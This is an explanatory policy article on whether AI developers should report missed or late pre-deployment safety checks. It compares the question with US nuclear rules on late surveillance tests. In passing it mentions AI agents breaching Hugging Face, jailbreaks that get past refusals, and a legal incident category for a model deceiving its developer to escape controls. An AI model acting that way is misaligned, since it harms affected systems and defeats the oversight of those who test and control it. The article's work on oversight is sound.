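# Should AI developers have to report missed pre-deployment safety checks?

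## Pre-deployment safety checks and how they lapse

A pre-deployment safety check is a test, review or publication that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model has promised or is legally required to complete by the time it releases the model. The checks apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Their main purpose is to find dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon or to break into well-defended computer networks without human direction. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models and decide for themselves whether the results allow a release.

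A check lapses when the developer skips it, finishes it late or runs it on a different version of the model. A lapse may do no harm, since the model may be harmless and a late test may confirm this. The dispute is over whether the developer should still have to file a lapse report with a regulator.

### From the end of training to release

Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds. A model first learns to predict text, and further training then teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse harmful requests. Developers run most safety checks around the end of this process. Many describe the checks in a safety framework, a published document that states which dangers the company tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it will do when a model crosses one. One detailed example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025),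 commits the maker of ChatGPT to measuring three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The first safety checks test a model's capabilities. OpenAI defines two thresholds in each field. A model at the "High" level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Testers ask the model about five stages of such a project, from the idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix failed laboratory procedures.

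Every model that the framework covers goes through a set of automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest a crossed threshold. If the scores leave doubt, the company can order slower work: laboratory studies, assessments by outside evaluators, or red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. To learn what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI uses the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out, so a pass is evidence of safety but well short of proof.

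A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. These include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and restricting access to trusted customers. The safeguards also need testing, because a model that refuses a plain request may comply with a cleverly worded one (a jailbreak). OpenAI's staff compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works, and the remaining risk.

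Outside testing is the least certain step. OpenAI promises independent evaluation of a model's capabilities only if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible", so a release without an outside test may not break any promise. Access has since widened. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company agreed in late 2026 to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its internal systems over longer periods, with access to training data, source code and unreleased models as their work requires.

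The results then go to people who can stop the release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used a panel of outside experts to grade such arrangements at nine developers. Its recommendations to OpenAI include ending the leadership's power to override the group.

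The last step is to publish a system card with the model, describing its safety tests and their results. Some developers call it a model card. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, is typical. It lists the product's tools, such as a web browser and a terminal for running code, and records the decision to treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each field and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property.

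These procedures change often. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*) and replaced it with the version described above in April 2025. By August 2026, it was rewriting the document again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Whether a check lapsed therefore depends on which version of the procedures applied on the day of release.

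### Why the released model can differ from the tested one

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. Developers save many checkpoints, and the one they release may be later than the one they tested, mostly because testing takes time. A laboratory study or a round of expert red-teaming can take weeks, and a company that waited for the final weights before starting would have to delay the release of a finished model. So testers often begin on an early checkpoint while training continues.

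Test results can themselves lead a developer to change a model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's account of two models that were easier to jailbreak than their predecessors. The company responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Testing is meant to prompt such adjustments, but earlier results then describe a slightly different model, so the developer has to decide which tests to run again.

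Models also change after release. A company may add tools, let customers train the model further, or produce a smaller and cheaper copy. OpenAI's framework covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, and minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Ordinary copies of a model that stayed below the High threshold usually need no further safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

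A difference between the tested and released versions is therefore not always a lapse. OpenAI deliberately tests a variant that hardly ever refuses, which makes the test stricter than one on the version customers receive. A difference is a lapse when the developer was supposed to check the released model but relied on results from another one.

### Where the duty to check comes from

In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Two of the commitments in the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), are relevant to missed safety checks. The companies would red-team major new models internally and externally, with attention to biological, chemical,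 radiological and cyber risks. They would also publish a report for every significant new public release, covering the safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

Both promises applied only to models more powerful overall than the existing frontier, which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies set no deadline for publishing reports. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* pointed out at the time that the commitments could not be enforced.

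Four large developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 organisations made a fuller set of promises, among them companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text, reproduced as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They promised not to deploy a model if they cannot bring its risks below the thresholds. Each organisation was to publish a safety framework by the next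 summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they implement these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They would still share those details with trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

The Seoul text left the details to each company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that developers typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, although the company had signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai. A company without a framework has fewer specific checks to miss, so counting only missed checks would favour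 the developers that promise least.

AI developers have begun to face legal duties in addition to their voluntary commitments. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, all of which build on frameworks that the companies write themselves. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal obligations and keeps it alongside its Preparedness Framework. The same test can therefore be a legal requirement, a voluntary promise or both, depending on which document contains it.

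### Four kinds of lapse

The word "lapse" covers four situations, which leave different things unknown about the model. The examples are invented.

- The developer never ran the test. A company promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons, and releases one without doing so.
- The developer ran the test after release. A company puts a model on sale on Monday and finishes its cyberattack test on Thursday.
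- The developer ran the test on another version. A company tests a checkpoint from March, trains the model for six more weeks, and relies on the March results when it releases the model in May.
- The developer ran the test but did not publish the result on time. A company completes all its tests before release and posts the promised system card a month late.

When a developer skips a test, nobody knows what it would have shown. A late test does supply the answer, but only after the company has released the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes the purpose of these assessments as finding out whether a model has certain capabilities and informing the decisions that follow. A late result can still inform a decision to withdraw the model or add safeguards, but not the decision to release it. When a system card is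 late, the company may have had all the information it needed before release, so that the delay affected only the public.

If a developer promised a system card by a certain date and the new model is on sale without one, outsiders can tell that the card is late. They cannot tell whether the safety tests ended weeks earlier, are still running, or never began. Even a card published on time can describe tests on an earlier checkpoint, and readers cannot tell unless the developer identifies the version tested.

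Lapses also differ from incidents and discovered weaknesses, which regulators may also want to hear about. An incident is an event in which harm occurred. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, that was an incident whether or not OpenAI had completed every required check. A discovered weakness is a problem found by a test that was carried out, like the loss of jailbreak resistance that OpenAI found and partly repaired in its GPT-6.2 models. A lapse concerns the developer's conduct, so it can occur even when the model is safe. It can also hide a weakness that the missing test would have found, which is the main reason to find out about lapses before any harm appears.

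### Three answers to the reporting question

A missed check may already trigger a company procedure. At OpenAI, staff can report suspected breaches of the Preparedness Framework, and the company has committed to investigating them and correcting any it confirms. Under this procedure, the matter stays within the company. Proposals for outside oversight disagree about what should happen next, for example when a company releases a model on Monday, tests it on Thursday and finds no sign of a dangerous capability.

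One answer is to report every lapse. The developer would notify the regulator about the Monday release, even though the result was good, because it decided to release without the evidence it had promised to obtain.

Another option is to require reports only of lapses that a late test does not clear. The developer would not have to report this lapse, because the model passed on Thursday. US nuclear plants have had a similar exemption since January 2001 for late equipment tests that the equipment then passes. The developer would still have to report if the model failed the late test or the test never took place.

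The remaining option is not to require lapse reports. Instead, the developer would publish its framework and test results, independent auditors would compare the two, and the authorities would punish any breach that came to light. Whether anyone discovered the missed Monday deadline would depend on how much the company published and how closely the auditors looked.

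## How US nuclear regulation treats a missed safety test

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses US nuclear power plants, used to require a written report whenever a plant missed a scheduled test of its safety equipment. Since 23 January 2001, it has not required one if the equipment passes the late test. Some late tests that the equipment fails still require a report, and a missed test still breaches the plant's licence. Nuclear power is therefore no longer an example of an industry that must report every missed check.

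### Technical specifications and surveillance tests

Every plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and required tests. The operator can change them only with the approval of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Some of the limits state which equipment must be working while the reactor runs. If a required pump breaks, the operator has a fixed time to repair it. If the repair takes longer, the operator has a further period to shut the reactor down. These times depend on how much the equipment matters to safety. One example in the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, a guide for plant operators last revised in 2013, allows seven days to repair a standby component and eight hours for the shutdown.

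Much of this equipment does nothing until an accident happens, so a fault can go unnoticed for weeks. Plants use surveillance tests to find such faults. Operators might start a standby pump, check the pressure at which safety valves open, or send charcoal from an air filter to a laboratory. Equipment is "operable" if it can perform its specified safety function. Each test is due at a set interval, such as every month, and the specifications may allow a short extension. A test is late once the interval and any extension have passed.

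A plant that runs every test on time can still operate for a while with undetected faults. A pump that breaks the day after a monthly test may stay broken until the next one. The NRC accepts that possibility when it approves the interval between tests, but a late test extends the time a fault could go undetected beyond what the NRC accepted.

### The licensee event report

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system*, the company that holds a plant's operating licence (the licensee) must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in writing within 60 days of discovering them. These include radioactive releases above certain limits, shutdowns that the plant's technical specifications require, and single faults that disable several safety systems. They also include any operation or condition that the specifications prohibit, with three exceptions.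 The licensee must report an event if it happened within three years before its discovery, however minor the component that started it.

The report must explain the event to a reader who understands nuclear plants in general but doesn't know this one. It gives the dates, the cause of each failure or human error if the company knows it, and how the staff found the problem. The company must also assess the safety consequences, including whether other equipment could have done the same job. It must describe what it will do to prevent a repeat, refer to any similar events it knows of at the plant, and name someone who can answer questions.

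More urgent events require a telephone call to the NRC within one, four or eight hours. A breach of the technical specifications requires a call only if it also meets one of the criteria for urgent events. The NRC uses the written report mainly to learn from experience. When the agency created the system in 1983, it wanted data to support engineering studies, analyse trends and spot the early signs of accidents. A report of a missed test might serve any of these purposes even if the equipment turned out to be sound.

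### From the 1983 rule to the 2001 exemption

The NRC wrote the 1983 rule partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The rule took effect on 1 January 1984 and required plants to report any operation or condition that their technical specifications prohibited. A plant that missed a test date breached its specifications, so it had to report the late test whatever the result.

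In June 1987 the NRC relaxed a different consequence of missing a test. Under the standard specifications of the time, a plant that discovered a missed test might have to treat the equipment as broken. For some equipment the permitted repair time was so short that the plant might have to shut down before anyone could run the test. In *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications (STS)* (1987), better known as Generic Letter 87-09, the NRC called it "overly conservative" to presume that the equipment was broken, because the vast majority of surveillance tests show that the equipment works. On this view, a missed test means only that the plant hasn't verified that the equipment works.

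The NRC therefore invited plants to add a delay of up to 24 hours to their specifications, so that staff could run the missed test before the repair and shutdown deadlines applied. It chose 24 hours by weighing the time needed to plan and perform a test against how much waiting would matter for safety. The covering letter dealt with shutdowns and did not mention event reports. The reporting rule stayed in force, with only minor changes, until 2001, so the letter was not the source of the reporting exemption.

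The 2001 exemption also rests on stronger evidence than the 24-hour delay. The NRC allowed the delay in 1987 for equipment that nobody had yet tested, because most equipment passes. To use the exemption, a plant must run the test and the equipment must pass.

Work on the exemption began in the late 1990s as part of a wider effort to cut reports of little value. By March 1999, NRC staff had proposed to stop requiring reports of late tests that equipment passed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, supported the proposal in *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50.72, Immediate Notification and 50.73* (1999). It reasoned that such reports were not significant because the equipment had remained operable throughout. The staff had planned only to revise the guide, but the committee asked them to put the exemption into the rule itself. The committee was also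 satisfied that other regulations, which it did not name, covered the NRC's response to excessively late tests and to plants that were late repeatedly.

Travers (1999), the NRC's executive director for operations, then took the proposal to the commissioners who head the agency. He wrote in *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors* that these reports had "proven to be of little significance" if the equipment worked when tested. The NRC (2000) gave the same reason in the final rule, published in October 2000.

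If a pump works on day 60, it was probably also working on day 50, because worn or broken machinery rarely repairs itself. This inference is weaker for faults that come and go, such as a loose electrical contact, and the NRC did not discuss these when it explained the change. It also did not give the number of late tests, the share that equipment had passed, or the number of plants that kept missing dates. The agency had 17 years of mandatory reports to judge from, so its conclusion had a basis in experience, but an outsider cannot check that conclusion from the explanation it gave.

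### What the commenters argued and what the change saved

The NRC received 27 comment letters on the proposed rule, 24 from plant operators, two from organisations of utilities, and one from a state agency. Nearly every commenter stood to gain from a lighter reporting burden, and no environmental or consumer group wrote in. Most supported the aims of the amendment but argued over other parts of it, such as a proposed new duty to report degraded components.

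The NRC's published summary of the main comments contains no argument specifically about late tests. The summary leaves out supportive remarks, so the most likely explanation is that the proposal met no serious opposition. Late tests came up only in a reply to a commenter who complained that the reporting rule ignored risk. The agency disagreed and cited the late-test exemption as an example, giving "lack of significance" as the reason for the exemption.

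Operators argued more broadly that reports of minor events took time and gave the regulator little information, an argument that also applies to late tests. Some commenters feared that reports of harmless "invalid actuations" would give people an exaggerated sense of the problems at nuclear plants. In an invalid actuation, a safety system starts although nothing in the plant requires it, for example because a worker drops an electrical lead during a test. The NRC replied that plants had reported these events since 1983 without, to its knowledge, causing undue alarm, and that the commenters had offered no example.

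The NRC still required companies to report many invalid actuations, because it uses those reports to estimate how reliably equipment responds to unplanned demands. To reduce the work, it let companies telephone within 60 days in most cases instead of writing a full report. It also kept written reports of very small radioactive releases, which may do no harm but would indicate a breakdown in the plant's controls. The NRC therefore still required reports of some events that may be harmless. It dropped reports of late tests that the equipment passed because it judged that it did not need that information.

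*Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors* (Travers, 2000) estimated that the whole amendment would save roughly 14,000 hours a year across 104 reactors. New procedures and training would take about 21,000 hours once. The NRC expected companies to file about 270 fewer written reports a year, at about 50 hours each, and make 180 fewer telephone calls, at about an hour and a half each. At the analysis's rate of about $78 an hour, one written report cost around $3,900.

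The estimate does not show how many of the 270 reports concerned late tests, and the amendment also ended reports of insignificant design problems and made several other changes. Even if all 270 had concerned late tests, the exemption would have spared plants fewer than three reports per reactor each year. The NRC did not expect its own review work to fall significantly. Because the burden on each plant was modest, the case for the exemption depends mainly on how little the NRC learned from the reports.

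### The three exceptions

The amended rule still requires a report of any operation or condition that the technical specifications prohibit, but the Code of Federal Regulations now lists three exceptions.

The first covers administrative specifications, such as those on the plant's organisational structure, the number of staff on a shift, their maximum working hours, and the procedures the plant must maintain. A company that reorganises its management before the NRC has approved the change has breached its specifications but does not have to file a report. The NRC also gives the example of a worker who fails to lock the door to a high-radiation area. This is generally not reportable as a breach of the specifications, although separate rules require reports of certain radiation exposures. The NRC's guidance had excluded almost all administrative breaches since 1983, and the amendment changed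 the rule's wording to match.

The second exception covers late tests. It applies if the event "consisted solely of a case of a late surveillance test", the company corrected the oversight and ran the test, and the equipment proved capable of performing its safety functions. A company therefore cannot use the exception if it never runs the test or if the late test was part of a larger breach. The word "oversight" suggests that the NRC was thinking of tests that companies forgot, but its guidance on the exception does not discuss deliberate delays.

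The exception sets no limit on how late the test may be. The NRC describes a plant that discovers, at the end of a ten-month refuelling outage, that it missed certain monthly tests during the outage. The specifications required these tests even during shutdown. The staff run them at once, and if the equipment passes, the company does not have to report, although it may have missed the same test several months in a row.

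Under the third exception, a company does not have to report a breach if, by the time someone noticed it, the plant's specifications had changed to allow what the plant did. Suppose a plant ran for ten days in 2010 with a broken pump when its specifications allowed seven. In 2011 the NRC approved a new limit of 14 days, and in 2012 an engineer noticed the old breach. The company would not have to report it. If the engineer had noticed it before the NRC approved the new limit, the company would have had to report it.

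The NRC added this exception after a commenter asked it to judge past events by a plant's current specifications. Many plants were then moving to improved standard specifications, and the commenter did not want them to report breaches of requirements that no longer applied. The NRC agreed, saying that an event has little significance if the specifications now allow it. The agency could reason this way because it approves every revision, whereas AI developers can revise their own safety frameworks without a regulator's consent.

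All three exceptions were still in force in July 2026. Part 53, the NRC's new licensing framework for commercial nuclear plants, repeats the exception for late tests.

### How the NRC dates a fault

A failed test shows that the equipment is broken, but usually not when it broke. The date matters because a company must report if the equipment was out of order for longer than the specifications allow. If the test was on time, the NRC says the company should assume that the fault began when the test found it. If the test was late, the company should assume that the fault began when the test was due. Firm evidence, such as the equipment's history or the cause of the failure, can override either assumption.

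In a hypothetical case, a plant must test a standby pump every 31 days. The specifications allow an extension of 25 per cent, or 7.75 days, so the test is due by day 38.75 at the latest. If the pump breaks, the company has seven days to repair it. If it can't, it has another eight hours to shut the reactor down, for a total of about 7.33 days. The company forgets the test and doesn't run it until day 60.

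If the pump fails on day 60, the company must assume that it has been broken since day 38.75. This assumed outage lasts 60 − 38.75 = 21.25 days, almost 14 days longer than the specifications allow, so the company has to report. If the pump passes on day 60, the exception applies and the company does not have to report. The table compares these outcomes with those of tests run on time or only slightly late.

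| Day of test | Result | Presumed start of fault | Presumed time out of order before the test | Report due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Fail | Day 31 | None | No, if the company repairs the pump within 7 days and 8 hours |
| 42 | Fail | Day 38.75 | 3.25 days | No, if the company repairs the pump within about 4 more days |
| 60 | Fail | Day 38.75 | 21.25 days | Yes |
| 60 | Pass | No fault | None | No |

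The company does not always have to file a report when the pump fails a late test. In this example, it avoids one if it has the pump working again by about day 46, 7.33 days after the final due date. The NRC is concerned with tests that are "substantially late".

The presumptions can also treat a shorter fault more severely than a longer one. If a pump fails an on-time test on day 31, the company does not have to report it, even though the pump may have been broken since day 1. If the pump instead fails a late test on day 60, the company has to report it, even though the pump may have broken that morning. The NRC accepts this because it does not want reports of routine events, in which a company tests on time, finds a fault and fixes it. A company that tests late can avoid reporting only if it has evidence that the fault was recent. If its records showed the pump running normally on day 55,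 for instance, the fault could have lasted five days at most, and no report would be due.

### When a test on time still leads to a report

A company that tested on time may also have to report if evidence shows that a component was out of order for too long. In one of the NRC's examples, a 30-day test finds a standby component out of order, and the staff trace the fault to maintenance 30 days earlier. Workers had assembled the component wrongly, and the test they ran afterwards was not good enough to reveal the mistake. The company therefore knows that the component was out of order for the whole 30 days. It must report because the limit was seven days plus eight hours.

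A slow result can have the same effect. The NRC describes a plant that takes charcoal samples from two parts of the control room's emergency air filter on day 1 and sends them to a laboratory. The plant keeps running, and on day 20 it learns that one sample has failed. The charcoal was already defective when the staff took the sample, so the fault is dated from then at the latest, not from the day the result arrived. The company has to report because that part of the filter was out of order for at least 20 days, and the specifications allowed only seven days plus six hours.

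If a plant tests several safety valves on schedule and more than one opens at the wrong pressure, the NRC treats the similar failures as a sign that the faults may have developed gradually. The company then has to investigate how the valves failed before it can assume that they all failed on the day of the test.

Equipment can also run normally and still be unfit for an accident. The NRC cites a real case in which an annual inspection found worn or cracked bearings in both of a plant's emergency diesel generators. The generators had been running before the inspection, but there was reasonable doubt that they could run as long as an emergency might require, so the event was reportable. In another example, a generator has lacked proper earthquake supports since the plant was built. Starting the generator each month would not reveal the defect, but the company must report it once an engineer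 finds that the generator could not do its job during an earthquake.

These cases show that passing a late test does not always excuse a company from reporting. The late-test exception depends on whether the equipment can perform its safety functions, and a passed test is good evidence of that only for the faults the test can detect. If a company later learns that equipment that passed a late test had a hidden defect, it must reassess how long the equipment was out of order and may have to report after all.

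### What stays in place when no report is due

A company that uses the exception has still breached its technical specifications. The NRC expects it to enter the missed test in its corrective action programme, the plant's internal system for recording problems, finding their causes and tracking the remedies. A missed test that the company does not report to the NRC should therefore still leave a written record, which the agency can inspect when it audits the programme.

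The exemption also covers only one item on the reporting list. If a late test shows that a single cause has disabled two independent backups in the same safety system, the company must report that under a separate heading. Generic Letter 87-09 gives plant staff 24 hours to run a missed test before they must treat the equipment as broken. If the test then shows that the equipment was out of order for longer than the specifications allow, the company must still report that to the NRC, even if it used the delay properly.

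Failing to send a required report is itself a violation. When the NRC amended the rule, it planned to grade such failures by how much they hampered its oversight. Failing to send a written report would normally be a Severity Level IV violation, while failing to make a required telephone call would be a more serious Level III violation if it substantially affected the agency's response.

The NRC was also revising its wider inspection and enforcement system at the time, and concluded that the reports it was giving up were not essential to the revised system. It asked the public for counterexamples and received none. This is weak evidence that none existed, given who commented. Plant operators knew the most about their own late tests and had little reason to argue for keeping the reports.

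The main loss was that the NRC, the states and the public became less likely to learn of a missed test without looking for it. After 2001, plants no longer had to report a late test to the NRC if the equipment passed. The NRC releases licensee event reports to the public, but a corrective action programme is a company's own record. Many states also have agreements under which plants inform them of problems, but the NRC's reporting requirements often determine when a plant must do so, so those states might not hear of a late test either. An NRC auditor can still find repeated late tests in one plant's records, but to find the same weakness at several plants, the agency would have to compare their records itself.

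## The case for reporting every missed check

A rule requiring developers to report every missed check would give an AI regulator the kind of notice that the NRC gave up in 2001. Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this rule for AI, but several writers have proposed mandatory reports of near misses or weakened safety claims, and much of their reasoning applies to missed checks too.

### Who has asked for it

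The nearest proposal comes from a researcher at Apollo Research, one of the organisations that test OpenAI's models. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would require developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with test results supporting each claim, that the model does not pose, for example, an unacceptable cyber threat. After release, if the developer discovered an event that weakened one of the claims, it would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if no one was harmed.

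Some lapses would meet that definition. If a developer supports a claim by citing a test of the released model, then discovers that its staff tested an older checkpoint, the test no longer supports the claim. But posting a system card a month late would not weaken any claim, and a late test that the model passes might strengthen one. Ortega's own examples concern what people do with a model after release, such as attacking an electricity substation, not tests that a developer failed to run.

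CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, CSET's researchers want mandatory reports of all incidents, however minor, and of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. A missed check does not clearly fit that definition, because the model may have behaved well. The index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades governments partly on whether incident reporting explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or "precursors of major risks". A missed check could count as a precursor, although the criterion does not mention it.

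Watchdog groups have mostly asked for measures other than reporting missed checks. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, which would report a test result rather than a missed test. Gallagher accuses four developers of breaking or bending their own rules, including OpenAI in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, but asks for independent standards and verification.

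Legislators have not gone as far as Ortega or CSET. The incident definitions in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all leave out missed checks. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident, and the AI Act limits "serious incidents" to harm that has occurred.

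Many countries do not require even serious AI incidents to be reported. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules on reporting them and found 27 provisions, some of them only recommendations, and 78 cases where it confirmed there was none. In most of these jurisdictions, a duty to report missed checks that caused no harm would be stricter than any current rule on reporting a disaster.

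### Patterns in harmless lapses

A regulator learns little from one late test, but ten at the same company suggest that it sets release dates without leaving time for testing, even if every model passes.

Suppose a developer finishes ten tests late each year, and one late test in fifty reveals a dangerous capability. If the developer had to report only the bad results, the regulator could expect one report every five years (10 × 1/50 = 0.2 a year). If the results are independent, the regulator would have about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of receiving at least one report in the first year. If the developer had to report every late test, the regulator would have ten reports by the end of the first year and could ask about the release schedule before a dangerous model reached customers. The figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever lapses are common and bad results are rare.

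Other patterns involve several companies. Five developers might each finish a biology test late because they all rely on the same overbooked laboratory. Each would know about its own delay, but only a body that received all five reports could find the common cause.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to problems that appear after release. It notes that governments collect reports of near misses, equipment failures and medical complications in other fields, and argues that pooling such reports narrows the gap between what the industry knows and what the government knows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also values incident and near-miss reports because they expose systemic weaknesses in existing controls. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, although mature high-risk industries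 routinely track them as part of detecting incidents.

This literature is about events and does not show that missed tests predict accidents. The most direct evidence, from nuclear power, suggests that they do not. After 17 years, the NRC stopped requiring reports of harmless late tests because it saw little significance in them. AI regulators have no such record, and they have reason to doubt that the nuclear result applies to AI. Nuclear plants repeat familiar tests on familiar equipment that nearly always passes, while AI developers test each new model for abilities that all earlier models may have lacked. These are good reasons to collect the reports for some years, but weaker reasons to require them permanently.

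### Who decides whether a lapse mattered

The best-documented example of a developer judging its own lapses comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A year later it reviewed how well it had kept to the policy, and in October 2024 it disclosed the results. Anthropic (2026) still lists four shortfalls on its page of policy updates:

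- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval that the policy allowed.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without changing the policy, which on one reading required a policy update.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts.
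- It had not explicitly designed the evaluations in one field to establish a sixfold safety margin for growth in the scale of its models.

The company found that all four posed "minimal risk". Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that staff used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, that the replacement tasks gave a more accurate assessment, and that the results still showed that the models were far enough from the danger thresholds. The company concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. It then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work.

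These judgements may all have been right, but the company that missed the deadline also decided that the delay was harmless and chose the new, looser deadline. The third shortfall also weakens the reassurance about the others, because a test that fails to draw out a model's full ability can make the model seem further from a threshold than it is. Anthropic considered the risk of a large error low and recorded the limitations in an internal report, but outsiders had only the published summary.

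Developers can also have a strong interest in judging their own models leniently. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, wrote in a passage quoted by Gallagher that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. A company that is already selling a model faces similar pressure when it assesses the results of a late test, because a bad result could mean withdrawing the product.

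A lapse report could include the company's own assessment of the consequences, as a nuclear plant's event report does. This would address the usual objection that the developer knows its model better than any official does. The regulator could accept the company's assessment in most cases, and the rule would only prevent the company from being the sole judge.

Anthropic's late evaluation was also an unusual lapse because it was a recurring test due at a fixed interval, which makes it closer to a nuclear surveillance test than to a check tied to a launch. If the nuclear exemption applied to AI, Anthropic would not have had to report the delay, since the models tested below the thresholds.

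### A trigger that needs little judgement

A company can apply a rule that covers every lapse if it knows when a check was due, when its staff finished it and which version of the model they tested. Limiting the rule to significant lapses would also require somebody to estimate how much harm might have followed.

Ortega makes this point about the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" outcomes such as deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Ortega imagines a developer that learns its model will help someone flood a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If no expert on water systems is on duty, staff may be unable to tell whether this qualifies as a serious hazard. Ortega wants companies to have a "clear algorithm" for such decisions and finds examples in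 nuclear power, where plants must report whenever certain safety systems start. In 2024 the operator of a Connecticut plant notified the NRC that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of an accident that would have required it.

A clear trigger also makes enforcement easier. If a test was due on 1 May and the developer finished it on 4 May without reporting the delay, the regulator can prove a violation from the dates alone. It does not have to show that the model was dangerous, which might take months and require access to the model.

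However, it is only clear when a developer must report a missed check if its original promise was clear. OpenAI's promise of outside evaluation is qualified and sets no deadline. Anthropic called its own definition of the evaluation interval ambiguous, so even the three-day delay depended partly on how one read the policy. A rule that required reporting every missed check would work well for checks with a named test, model version and deadline, but badly for others.

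A reporting duty would also give developers a reason to promise fewer checks. Ortega concedes that companies could reduce their reporting by making fewer claims in their national security cases, and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims. A rule on missed checks would need a similar remedy, such as a minimum set of tests, with deadlines, required by law.

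### Checks that only the developer can see

Most accidents leave a trace, such as an injured person, a damaged system or a news story. Public databases of AI incidents depend on these traces because they draw on press coverage and public submissions. A test that nobody ran leaves nothing for an outsider to find. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their frameworks at all. The public knows about Anthropic's three-day delay because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

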